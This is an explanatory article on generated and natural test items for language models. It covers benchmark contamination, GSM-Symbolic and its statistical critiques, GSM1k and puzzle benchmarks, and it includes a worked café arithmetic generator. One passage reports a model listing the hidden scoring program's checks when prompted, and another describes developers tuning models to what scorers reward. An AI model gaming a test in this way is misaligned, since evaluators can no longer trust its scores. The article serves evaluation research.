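# Generated test items for language models: how they are built and whether they predict real-world reliability

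## Why evaluators generate their own test items

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text and can then answer questions, write code or use other software to carry out longer tasks. Developers, customers and government institutes compare these models using benchmarks, which are sets of test items. An item is one question or task together with the rule for scoring the answer. For example, GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems, MATH contains competition mathematics problems, and SWE-bench contains faults that programmers reported in real software. These are all natural items, meaning that they come from human exams, documents, code or everyday use, or that a person wrote them for the test.

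Most benchmarks are public so that anyone can check a published score, but developers gather their training text from the same internet. If test items or close paraphrases of them end up in a model's training data, this is called contamination. The score then reflects both what the model can do and what it has already seen, and there is no way to tell from the score how much each contributed. Contamination is the main reason evaluators make synthetic items, which a program or a language model produces for testing. It is a separate and harder question whether a good score on such items means that the model will work reliably for the people who use it.

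### How a public test leaks

The simplest way for a model to learn test items is from verbatim copies in its training data. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), researchers at Xinxu AI and GAIR tested four base models (models that have finished the first and largest stage of training but have not yet been turned into assistants). They gave each model a few solved examples and one benchmark question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some of the models wrote out other questions from the same test set, with the correct answers, even though neither was in the input. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the question, its options or context, and the reference answer all matched. By that rule, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K and 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, including a typo in one of the tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced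 0.8% of GSM8K and 9.1% of HumanEval.

When the researchers marked every leaked item as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first of the four models to last. This correction is harsh, because a model may well be able to solve a problem it has also memorised. However, a test set that a model does not reproduce may still have been in its training data.

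Paraphrased test questions are harder to find in training data than exact copies. In July 2026 a German consortium released Soofi S, an open model for German and English, and soon had to correct its report. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) disclose in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* that the training data contained reworded questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, in English and in machine-translated German. The consortium had meant to include only reworded practice questions from 25 benchmarks. GPQA has no practice questions, but its whole test set is online under the default label "train", and the consortium's program selected questions by label.

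During the training phase that included this data, the model's score on the hardest part of GPQA rose from 32.3 to 43.4. Nobody noticed, because its scores also rose by 18.3 points on HumanEval and by 9.0 on a set of science and mathematics questions over the same period. Outsiders found the test questions by reading the published training data. Most developers do not publish their training data, so a similar mistake by one of them would probably have gone unnoticed.

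The consortium now runs the standard check, which screens its training data for sequences of words that also occur in the tests. This check is weak against the kind of rewording that caused the original problem, and it can't catch overlap in sources it isn't run on. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that 175 of 450 logic items shared a run of thirteen words with the training data. The items and the matching training data came from the same collection, which the script that checked the other sources had skipped. Removing the overlapping items changed the scores of individual training variants by 0.7 to 22.2 points.

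A developer can also raise a model's score without any test item entering the training data, by training the model on similar tasks, adapting it to the answer format or guessing what the scoring program rewards. Gavin Lo and Justin Lo built MaxxBench to expose this by altering the requirements or the starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, an existing coding benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison and found that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of that drop may be because the altered tasks are harder.

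Another observation about Kimi-K3.1-Pro is harder to dismiss. One task in another benchmark requires a four-part harmonisation in the style of Bach. When prompted to list its instructions, the model output the four vocal ranges that the hidden scoring program checks, none of which appear in the task description.

Leaked test questions distort comparisons between models less than one might think, at least for older models. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared the results of 47 public models on the original and reworded versions of four benchmarks. The rank correlation, which measures how closely two tests agree on the order of the models on a scale from -1 to 1, was 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places. If every developer's data contains the same leaked questions, all scores rise together. The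 order becomes unreliable when one model's training data contains many more leaked questions than its rivals' data, as happened with ERNIE. Even an accurate ranking does little to help a hospital or a bank decide whether a model is good enough, because the scores are still inflated.

Xiao and Cheng also examined models deliberately trained on test questions. For models trained on reworded questions, comparing scores on the original and reworded versions did not reveal the contamination. Comparing the reworded questions with newly generated equivalents did reveal it, because these models scored about 33 percentage points higher on the rewordings than on the new items, relative to an uncontaminated model.

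### What copies of a test do to a model

Observations of finished models don't show how much leaked test material it takes to raise scores. *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, January 2026) reports an experiment that controlled the amount. The researchers trained small language models from scratch, with between 34 million and 344 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on ordinary web text mixed with 0, 1, 3, 10 and so on up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. They kept the total amount of text the same for each model size, so the copies replaced some of the web text.

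The MATH test set has 5,000 problems, or about 1.4 million tokens (the word pieces a model reads). Each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so larger models trained on more text. A hundred copies of the test set made up about a fifth of the smallest model's training text and about 2% of the largest model's.

Models with ten or fewer copies of the test problems and solutions in their training data scored close to zero, like the uncontaminated models. At around a hundred copies, scores jumped to the maximum. Schaeffer and colleagues then tested the models on two altered versions of the problems, one reworded with the same numbers and one with only the numbers changed. Scores on both fell to the level of the uncontaminated models, at most 0.04%, however many copies the models had been trained on. Even dozens or hundreds of copies of the full solution did not help once the numbers had changed,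 which is a strong argument for changing the numbers in test items.

Models' error in predicting the text of the reference solutions was a more sensitive sign of contamination than their scores. For models not trained on the test set, this error should level off at some floor, however much computing power the developer uses. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated that floor at 3.594. A single copy of the test set in the training data brought almost all of the models below it, long before any effect showed up in their answers.

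The memorised solutions were also easily disrupted. A language model normally picks each next token with some randomness. When the researchers raised that randomness from zero to the usual setting of 1, the score of models trained on 1,000 copies fell by a factor of 40. The effect was greater for long solutions, because each extra token is another chance to depart from the memorised text. Longer training on fresh text also weakened the effect of the copies.

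These models are far too small to do competition mathematics, so the experiment measured only memory. In a large model, memory and ability work together, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment could not observe this. The test data also made up an extreme share of the training data. In the roughly 27 trillion tokens used to train Soofi S, a hundred copies of MATH would be about five parts in a million. The experiment shows what pure recall looks like and which changes to an item make it fail, but not how many points of a large model's score come from recall.

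### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bug reports from 12 open-source software projects. The model receives the report and the code, and its repair counts if it passes hidden tests. OpenAI paid software engineers in 2024 to select these 500 tasks from a larger set. For a year and a half, almost every major developer reported a score. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on 23 February 2026, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

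One problem with the benchmark SWE-bench Verified is contamination. All the leading models that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original repair or details of the task description for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the task's identification number. Many of the benchmark's hidden tests are also wrong. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model had failed to solve consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Because they reviewed only tasks that had caused trouble, the 59.4% figure is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group's page on the benchmark, now carries the label "Flawed".

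### What could replace a public fixed test

*Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to protect a fixed test without replacing it. A benchmark's makers can insert a unique string of characters so that developers can filter the file out of their training data, but this works only if developers choose to do so. They can encrypt the items, which protects them only until someone exposes the key. They can also withhold the answers, but then everyone depends on one central scorer.

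Keeping the whole test private goes further, but Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) object in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* that this makes independent verification harder. For example, according to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), an evaluation on withheld test data confirmed the model's results, but the company that ran the evaluation belongs to the consortium that released the model. Private tests are also expensive. For one of its benchmarks, OpenAI has experts write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the answers.

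Evaluators can instead collect new natural items after a model's training has ended, such as this month's exam questions or fault reports. They have to keep collecting them, though, and as Al-Lawati and colleagues point out, scores are hard to compare from year to year when the test keeps changing. Rewording old items may take less work, but it can change their difficulty. On HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible ending of a short text, Xiao and Cheng found that even models that had not been trained on the test items scored about 21 percentage points lower on the reworded version.

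That leaves generation. Once the generator (the program or model that produces the items) exists, further items cost next to nothing. The price is that the items contain only what the generator puts into them, including its mistakes. The main methods are these:

- A program fills the blanks of a template with new names, numbers or facts and computes the answer.
- An algorithm constructs puzzles whose difficulty the evaluator can set.
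- An author or a program invents a language or a body of facts that no training text contains, and the questions concern these.
- A program hides a piece of information in a long document for the model to find.
- A language model writes the questions, often from a document that it receives for the purpose.
- A program or a language model breaks working code, and the model under test has to repair it.
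- A language model plays the customer, patient or developer with whom the model under test must deal.
- A language model writes a scenario with an opportunity for misconduct, and the evaluators record what the model under test does.

### A generator small enough to check by hand

The first method is simple enough to carry out on paper. Take this template, in which the letters in braces are blanks:

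> A café charges {a} euros for a cup of tea and {b} euros for a slice of cake. Mira orders {n} things in all, at least one of each, and pays {t} euros. How many slices of cake does she order?

The evaluator sets a range for each blank: tea costs 2 to 4 euros (a), cake costs 5 to 9 euros (b), the order has 5 to 12 things (n), and the total is between 20 and 59 euros (t). If Mira ordered only tea, she would pay a × n. Replacing a cup of tea with a slice of cake adds b − a, so the number of slices is (t − a × n) / (b − a).

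Most random totals give nonsensical answers, such as half a slice, so the generator needs a solvability check to confirm that the formula yields a whole number from 1 to n − 1. If the result fails this check, the generator draws another total.

The random numbers come from a rule that starts with a seed. A real generator would use a standard software library, but the simple rule in this example multiplies the last number by 21, adds 17, and keeps the last two digits. Seed 14 then gives 11, 48, 25, 42, 99 and 96. To turn a number into a value within a range, the generator divides it by the number of values in the range and adds the remainder to the lowest value.

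| Random number | Blank | Value | Solvability check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | price of tea, a | 4 | |
| 48 | price of cake, b | 8 | |
| 25 | things ordered, n | 6 | |
| 42 | total, t | 22 | fails: six cups of tea alone cost 24 |
| 99 | total, t | 39 | fails: 15 / 4 = 3.75 slices |
| 96 | total, t | 36 | passes: 12 / 4 = 3 slices |

In the finished item, tea costs 4 euros, cake costs 8, and the bill for six things is 36 euros. The answer is 3 slices of cake, because three cups of tea and three slices cost 12 + 24 = 36 euros. Anyone who starts from seed 14 gets the same item. With seed 15, tea costs 4 euros, cake costs 9, the bill for eleven things is 54 euros, and the answer is 2.

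The item still needs a scoring rule. Here, a verifier, a program that checks answers, can compare the last number in the model's response with the computed answer. This check can fail. When Schaeffer and colleagues ran MATH's own reference solutions through a widely used scoring program, it marked only about 70% of them correct because it removed formatting that a later step needed. An evaluator should always run the answer key through the verifier before running a model.

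### New items and new types of task

Probably no one has published the question from seed 15, so a model is unlikely to have memorised its answer. But it is a standard type of school algebra problem, and training data will contain thousands of examples with apples and pears or adults' and children's tickets. A test can be independent of public data because its items are new or because the whole type of task is new. Putting new numbers into a familiar template, as the café question does, makes only the items new. GSM-Symbolic, a well-known benchmark that changes the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems, has the same limitation.

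The ranges above allow fewer than 900 different questions, so a developer who obtains the template could train a model on most of them and leave out the ones in the test. The model would then have been trained on precisely this task, even though no test item was in its training data. To create a new type of task, the evaluator would have to change what the model must work out, for example by writing the menu in an invented number system and explaining the system in the question. Even that task would be only partly new, because the model can draw on what it has learned about number systems in general.

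Whether this kind of practice spoils a test depends on what the score is meant to show. A company that needs a model to check invoices can accept a high score that comes from practice on thousands of similar sums. But the same practice undermines the score as evidence that the model can reason about unfamiliar problems.

### Two kinds of validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. In one task that OpenAI audited, the description asks for a change to a program that draws diagrams of code, but the hidden tests call a new function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. A programmer who makes the change correctly but chooses another name fails. The score on this item therefore partly measures whether a model can guess or remember the name, which favors a model that has seen the original repair.

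Predictive validity is how well test scores predict performance on something that matters outside the test. Suppose a software company scores ten models on generated programming faults, then uses all ten for three months and counts how many of each model's repairs its engineers accept. If the models with higher scores also have more repairs accepted, the test has predictive validity for that company's work. Working out how many models and items the comparison needs is a separate statistical problem.

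A test can have only one of two properties: measuring an ability well and predicting real-world reliability. A contaminated benchmark measures ability poorly, but it may still rank models roughly correctly if the developers with the best models also collect the most data. Generated algebra problems set in a café, with a flawless answer key, may measure elementary algebra very well without predicting how reliably a model answers customers' complaints.

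Generated items offer control, quantity and known answers. The evaluator can raise the number of things on Mira's order from 6 to 600 and change nothing else, which nobody can do with a fault report. Natural items offer the variety of real use, including complications that no template author would have thought of. In another of the tasks that OpenAI criticised, the original programmer had repaired three faults at once, but the description mentions only one of them and the hidden tests check all three. The task is defective as an exam question, but it is not so unusual as a request for help with software, and a generator that releases only complete and solvable items will never produce one like it. Measuring how much this omission reduces predictive validity requires scores for the same models on generated items, on natural ones and in actual use.

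## Changing the names and numbers in school arithmetic: GSM-Symbolic

GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, all of which can be solved with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In October 2024 a team at Apple published *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh et al., 2024), which introduced a generator built on 100 of these questions. The team tested 25 models on the new versions, and most scores fell. They argued that language models copy solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. Posts about the study drew millions of views. Most of the evidence for that argument has since turned out to be weaker than it looked, for reasons that have more to do with the test items than with the models.

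### How one question becomes fifty

One of the 100 questions is about a woman who gets out toys for her nephew. In shortened form, its template looks like this:

> {Name} gets out {x} building blocks, {y} stuffed animals and {z} stacking rings for her {relative}. She then buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the number of toys to {total}. How many balls are in the tube?

Here x, y and z lie between 5 and 100, the total lies between 100 and 500, the answer lies between 85 and 200, and the four kinds of toy must add up to the total. Filling in the blanks twice gives two variants:

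| | Blocks | Animals | Rings | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GSM8K question | 31 | 8 | 9 | 62 | 14 |
| Variant 1 (Valeria and her nephew) | 71 | 47 | 30 | 238 | 90 |
| Variant 2 (another possible draw) | 24 | 63 | 18 | 217 | 112 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the templates by program and by hand. The program confirmed that none of the original values remained in a template's text and that putting them back gave the original answer. Reviewers then read ten random variants of each template. After testing the models, they rechecked every question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. These checks can detect broken items, but not valid variants that are harder than the original.

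The researchers generated 50 variants from each of the 100 templates, for 5,000 items in all. They arranged these in 50 sets, each with one variant of every template. Each model therefore received 50 scores on the variants, plus one on the 100 originals. Every prompt began with eight solved examples and included an instruction to work step by step.

### What the 2024 models did

The researchers counted 21 of the 25 models whose score on the original questions was towards the upper end of their 50 scores on the variants, or above them all. The table shows some of the results in per cent, with harder versions of the test in the last two columns.

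| Model | 100 originals | Variants | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 | 42.0 | 30.5 | 4.0 | 10.1 |

Changing only the names lowered scores a little, and changing the numbers lowered them more. Scores also varied between sets. Gemma2-9b, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst, and the gap for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini was around 15 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues found even the smaller variation from changed names "striking and concerning", because a pupil who understands a problem should solve it whatever the people in it are called.

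GSM-Symbolic made questions longer by adding clauses. In one question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. Adding a third rate of $0.30 after 25 minutes lowers the total to $24, and adding a 25% discount on bills over $10 lowers it to $18. Small models did far worse on these longer versions, while the accuracy of o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a problem at length before answering, stayed above 90%.

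These results all come from models from 2024 or earlier, most of them small. Even then, changing the names and numbers barely affected the best models' scores, and GPT-4o's fell by only a tenth of a point.

### How much of this is chance?

In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a 2025 blog post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov argue that the variation between sets is unremarkable. If a model answers each question correctly with probability p, independently of the other questions, the number of correct answers in a set of 100 has a variance of 100 × p × (1 − p). Gemma2-9b averaged 79%, which gives a variance of about 16.5 and a standard deviation of about 4 points. The best and worst of 50 such sets would typically be about 18 points apart, but the actual gap was a little over 12 points.

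The same formula explains why scores varied more on the longer questions. Since p × (1 − p) is largest when p is 0.5, the variation grows as a model's score falls from 90% towards 50%. Mirzadeh and colleagues had taken this increase as a sign that models were struggling to match patterns.

Ivanova and colleagues then tested whether each model's drop was larger than chance would explain, at the 5% level. They found no significant difference between originals and variants for 21 of the 25 models. Gemma-7b, Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 and Phi-2 did significantly worse on the variants, and Llama3-8b did significantly better. They also tested the largest model from each of seven families together and found a drop that was just significant (p = 0.047). The same test on the smallest model from each family did not find a significant drop (p = 0.078).

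Two of the four significant results probably come from a mistake in the published data. The table in the GSM-Symbolic paper gives Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version (trained to follow instructions) the same score on the variants, 25.6%, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. Llama3-8b and its instruction-tuned version also share a score, 74.6%. Two different models are unlikely to match to the decimal, so someone probably entered the instruction-tuned model's score for both versions in each pair. When Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran the models in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Gemma-7b scored 48.0% on the originals and 47.7% on the variants. Llama3-8b fell by 7.6 points, whereas the original table shows a rise of 13.6.

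In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the differences they reported are not significant under Ivanova's assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. They argue that a solver that has really understood a question will get every renamed version right, so it makes no sense to treat its answers as coin flips. This is a fair point about names, because a model that solves a sum for Anna and fails it for Valeria is unreliable whether or not the difference is statistically significant. Gemma2-9b did fail renamed versions of questions it had solved. The point is weaker for numbers, because larger numbers leave more room for slips.

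The numbers did get larger. In the toy question, the original total is 62 and the original answer is 14, but the template allows no total below 100 and no answer below 85, so it can't reproduce the question it came from. To see how this might affect accuracy, Ivanova and colleagues measured how well two small models add numbers of different lengths. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in the toy question right 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges, and 86.6% with smaller ranges that include the original values. That difference of 4.5 points is close to the model's whole drop of 5.9 points on GSM-Symbolic. For the instruction-tuned Llama3-8b, the difference was only 0.8 points. These estimates come from a single template, though, and the other 99 may have had better ranges.

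### Why 5,000 variants are not 5,000 independent items

All 50 variants of the toy question need the same three steps, so a model that solves one will probably solve most of the others. When Długosz and colleagues tested Gemma2-27b-it, it got every variant right or every variant wrong for 56 of the 100 templates. For those templates, testing one variant would have given the same result as testing all 50.

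A standard formula from survey statistics converts such a collection into an equivalent number of independent items:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the total number of items, m is the number of variants per template, and r is the correlation between a model's results on two variants of the same template. If r is 0, two variants are no more alike than two unrelated questions. If r is 1, the model always gets all of a template's variants right or all of them wrong. GSM-Symbolic has n = 5,000 and m = 50. With r = 0.5, the effective number is

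5,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.5) = 5,000 / 25.5 ≈ 196.

The variation between sets shows that 0.5 is a realistic value for small models. Every set contains one variant of each template, so differences in difficulty between templates do not make the sets' scores vary. This reduces the variance from 100 × p × (1 − p) to 100 × p × (1 − p) × (1 − r). For Gemma2-9b, the published standard deviation is 2.99 points, which is a variance of 8.9 instead of the 16.5 given by the first formula, so r is about 0.46. The same calculation gives about 0.48 for Phi-2 and 0.28 for GPT-4o.

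For a model that scores 80%, the margin of error would be about 1.1 points either way with 5,000 independent items, but 5.6 points with 196. Generating more variants of each template hardly helps, because even 100,000 items, with 1,000 variants per template, would be equivalent to only 200 independent ones. Writing more templates helps more. If the 5,000 items came from 500 templates with ten variants each, they would be equivalent to about 909 independent items.

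These margins apply to estimates of how well a model would do on other problems of this kind. The drop from originals to variants is measured within the same 100 templates, so the difficulty of each template largely cancels out. But each original question appears only once, so luck on those 100 answers does not cancel out. For a model at 80%, with r = 0.5, that luck gives the drop a standard error of about 2.8 points. A drop therefore has to reach 5 or 6 points to be distinguishable from chance.

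### The re-evaluation of 20 open models

Długosz and colleagues used a statistical method that takes the templates into account. They ran 20 of the original 25 models again, leaving out OpenAI's four and one that they could not get to work. To each model's results they fitted a mixed model, which is an equation with two kinds of terms:

log-odds of a correct answer = baseline + effect of being a variant + difficulty of the template

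The log-odds are the logarithm of p / (1 − p). The number of interest is the effect of being a variant, which has a single value for each language model. The difficulty of the template is a random effect, meaning that each of the 100 templates has its own value, which the method treats as a draw from a normal distribution. To estimate the uncertainty of the result, the researchers drew 100 templates at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and refitted the equation. They did this 2,000 times for each model.

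In the latest version of their paper, 8 of the 20 models have a statistically significant drop. Phi-2 fell by 20.3 points, from 60.0% to 39.7%, and the other seven fell by 6.9 to 8.5 points. However, 20 tests at the 5% level should produce about one false alarm by chance. After a correction for this, only Phi-2's drop remains significant.

A small general drop, including in the other models, seems more likely than none. Of the 20 models, 19 scored lower on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. A test with only 100 originals will usually miss a drop of that size in a single model. The 20 results are not independent, however, because the models come from a few families and all answered the same questions.

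It is unclear whether the drop has anything to do with reasoning. Długosz and colleagues compared all the whole numbers in the originals with those in the variants and found a clear shift towards larger numbers in the variants. The largest gap between the two distributions is 12 percentage points. Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range of numbers did not increase significantly, although they mentioned widening some ranges to get enough valid variants.

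To measure the effect, Długosz and colleagues calculated a number load for each question, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers. The load is about 5.1 for the original toy question and about 7.4 for the Valeria variant. When they added this load to the equation, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models. It remained significant for Phi-2, Gemma2-9b, Llama3-8b and Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics.

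They also asked the eight models to write a short program for each question, so that the computer did the arithmetic. Phi-2 then scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the variants, so its earlier large drop apparently came from calculation errors rather than misreading the questions. With a more structured version of the programming prompt, none of the eight models had a significant drop. However, changing the prompt affects more than the arithmetic, and the researchers still think learned patterns best explain the results for Gemma2-9b and Mathstral.

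Errors can be hard to sort into kinds, as one answer to the Valeria question shows. Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 added 71, 47 and 30 and got 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted 238 toys from 158, got −80, and wrote that the question contained an error. The answer combines a slip in arithmetic with a different kind of error, subtracting in the wrong direction.

None of these 20 models has more than 27 billion parameters, and all of them are now old. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 14 mostly newer models, including GPT-5.1, o3, Gemini 2.5 and Grok 3. All 14 scored lower on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, but the drop is now small, ranging from 0.5 to 5.2 points and averaging 2.4. Memorisation may still account for some of it. While checking their own rewritten questions, Singh and colleagues found some whose numbers had been changed by mistake, and models sometimes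 still gave the answer to the original question.

### The irrelevant clause

The most dramatic result of the 2024 study came from a version of the test that adds a clause to every question that sounds relevant but should not affect the answer. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but Llama3-8b and OpenAI's o1-mini both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

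GPT-4o fell from 94.9% on the ordinary variants to 63.1% on questions with the added clause, and Phi-3-mini fell from 80.7% to 18.0%. Chance can't explain drops this large, and Ivanova and colleagues found them statistically significant for all 25 models. Mirzadeh and colleagues also put eight solved variants of the same question, without the clause, before the test question. Some of the weaker models improved a lot, but some models that had done better on the ordinary questions did not.

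The clauses are the weak point. In another published example, a café sells sourdough loaves for $9 and muffins for $3, and someone buys ten of each. The question is how much more the loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The official answer is $60, the difference in cost between all ten loaves and all ten muffins. Both o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39, which is reasonable given the "if" in the question. Mirzadeh and colleagues never released this dataset, so outsiders cannot count how many of its clauses have the same problem.

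In March 2026, independent researchers made a replacement and ran the test again with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They took ten variants of each of the 100 templates and had Claude Opus 4.6 add an irrelevant clause to each variant, which gave 945 usable questions. The models' scores fell almost as much on these questions as in the original study.

The researchers then had GPT-5.5, a model from a different developer, audit the clauses. It classed only 117 of the 945, about 12%, as truly irrelevant. For example, it rejected a remark that three of a basketball player's shots had turned out to be worth two points instead of three, which could change the total. It kept a discount for customers who buy at least 50 items, in a question about a smaller purchase. On the 117 remaining questions, the drop was between 0 and 2 points, and the researchers could not distinguish it from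 zero for any of the three models.

The researchers tested the version of GPT-4o that was current in 2024, and it failed on the unaudited questions but handled the audited ones, so better models don't explain why the drop vanished. Most of the drop instead seems to come from clauses that a sensible reader might take into account.

Claude Opus 4.6 also audited the clauses and kept 36% of them. The two auditors agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The drop vanished with either auditor's selection, so the result doesn't depend on which auditor was right, but the share of clauses that are ambiguous remains very uncertain.

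The audit may also have removed difficult clauses along with the ambiguous ones. Many of the remaining clauses are almost explicitly irrelevant, such as the discount for 50 items or a worker's days off in an earlier month. The clause about small kiwis is more tempting, but 190 is clearly the right answer because small kiwis still count toward the total. The re-run shows that models can ignore obviously irrelevant details, but it is less informative about irrelevant details that seem to matter.

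The original scoring rule is doubtful for someone who wants to use a model. People usually have a reason for mentioning a detail in a request, so a model that treats the detail as relevant will often be right. A test that penalises this measures the model's ability to recognise the conventions of school problems as much as its reasoning.

### GSM1k, a twin written by people

Since GSM-Symbolic only puts new names and numbers into old problems, a model that had memorised the steps for each of the 100 questions could get full marks without being able to solve a different one. Evaluators need new problems to find out whether models can do school arithmetic in general.

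*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) presents GSM1k, a test of 1,205 problems that people wrote to imitate GSM8K in style and difficulty. The writers worked for the data company Scale AI and used no language models. For each new problem, they saw three GSM8K problems with a given number of steps and wrote one with the same number.

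Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the company discarded any problem where the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this stage and 1,375 passed a final quality check. The researchers then removed 170 so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K, a precaution that GSM-Symbolic lacked.

A twin is only useful if it is as hard as the original, and Zhang and colleagues checked this in three ways:

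- They showed people four GSM8K problems and one new one and paid them for picking the odd one out. People succeeded 21.8% of the time, and guessing would give 20%.
- They had 14 people solve as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. The average was 4.07 for GSM8K and 4.36 for GSM1k, so the new problems may be slightly easier.
- They tested two older language models that could not have seen GSM8K in training, and these scored about the same on both.

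Because the two tests are so closely matched in difficulty, a lower score on GSM1k suggests that a model's GSM8K score is inflated. The largest gaps were about 8 points. Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's scored lower on GSM1k in almost every size and version, as did the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families to a lesser degree. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models of the time had little or no gap, and some Claude models scored higher on GSM1k than on GSM8K.

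Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap. The company seems unlikely to have kept GSM8K out of the training data for that model alone, so Zhang and colleagues lean towards the view that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems even if it has also seen the test. Models with inflated scores could do arithmetic too. Phi-2, for example, scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them.

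Leaked test questions explain only part of the gaps. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the GSM8K questions (a sign of having seen them) tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps but assigned the questions a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with generated data about solution steps, which may have passed on the reasoning behind GSM8K answers without the questions. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K questions in their training data but no noticeable gap.

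In 2024, Phi-2 and the small Mistral models lost points on both GSM1k and GSM-Symbolic, while the leading models lost hardly any. The size of the losses differed between the two tests. Phi-2 lost 6 points on GSM1k, but 11.6 on GSM-Symbolic in the original study and 20.3 in the re-evaluation. The prompts were not the same, but the larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic's questions are probably part of the reason.

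The human-written test, GSM1k, is also more precise for its size. Its 1,205 problems are separate, so they give roughly six times as much information about a model's general ability as the 5,000 variants do at r = 0.5. But GSM1k can't isolate the cause of a score difference, because each of its problems differs from every GSM8K problem in many ways at once. With a template, an evaluator can change only the names, or only the numbers, and see which of them affects the score.

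A twin like GSM1k also takes a lot of work to replace. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private at first and promised to publish it by June 2025. Once a twin is public, people have to write and check about 2,000 new problems to make the next one.

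## Puzzles of adjustable difficulty: the Illusion of Thinking and BeyondBench

GSM-Symbolic made arithmetic questions harder by adding clauses, but a question about phone bills stops making sense if it has too many. A puzzle can be made much larger without changing its rules. The evaluator picks a size, an algorithm sets up the starting position, and the model answers with a list of moves. A simulator then carries out the moves one by one, keeping track of the position. It rejects the answer at the first illegal move, and otherwise compares the final position with the goal. Any valid solution counts, and the evaluator can see where a failed attempt went wrong.

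In June 2025 a team at Apple, including some of the GSM-Symbolic researchers, used four such puzzles to test reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. Critics soon pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution.

### The four puzzles

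- Tower of Hanoi: N disks of different sizes sit on one of three pegs. The player moves them all to another peg, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2^N − 1 moves.
- Checker Jumping: N red and N blue checkers stand in a row on either side of an empty square and must swap sides. A checker can slide forward into the empty square or jump over one checker of the other colour, but can't go back. This takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves.
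- River Crossing: N actors and their N agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The boat held two people for two or three pairs, and three people for more.
- Blocks World: the player rearranges N stacked blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack. The number of moves grows roughly in line with N.

Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and compared DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, with its ordinary model, V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on large ones. As puzzles approached the size where accuracy fell to zero, the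 reasoning models began to think less, although they had plenty of tokens left.

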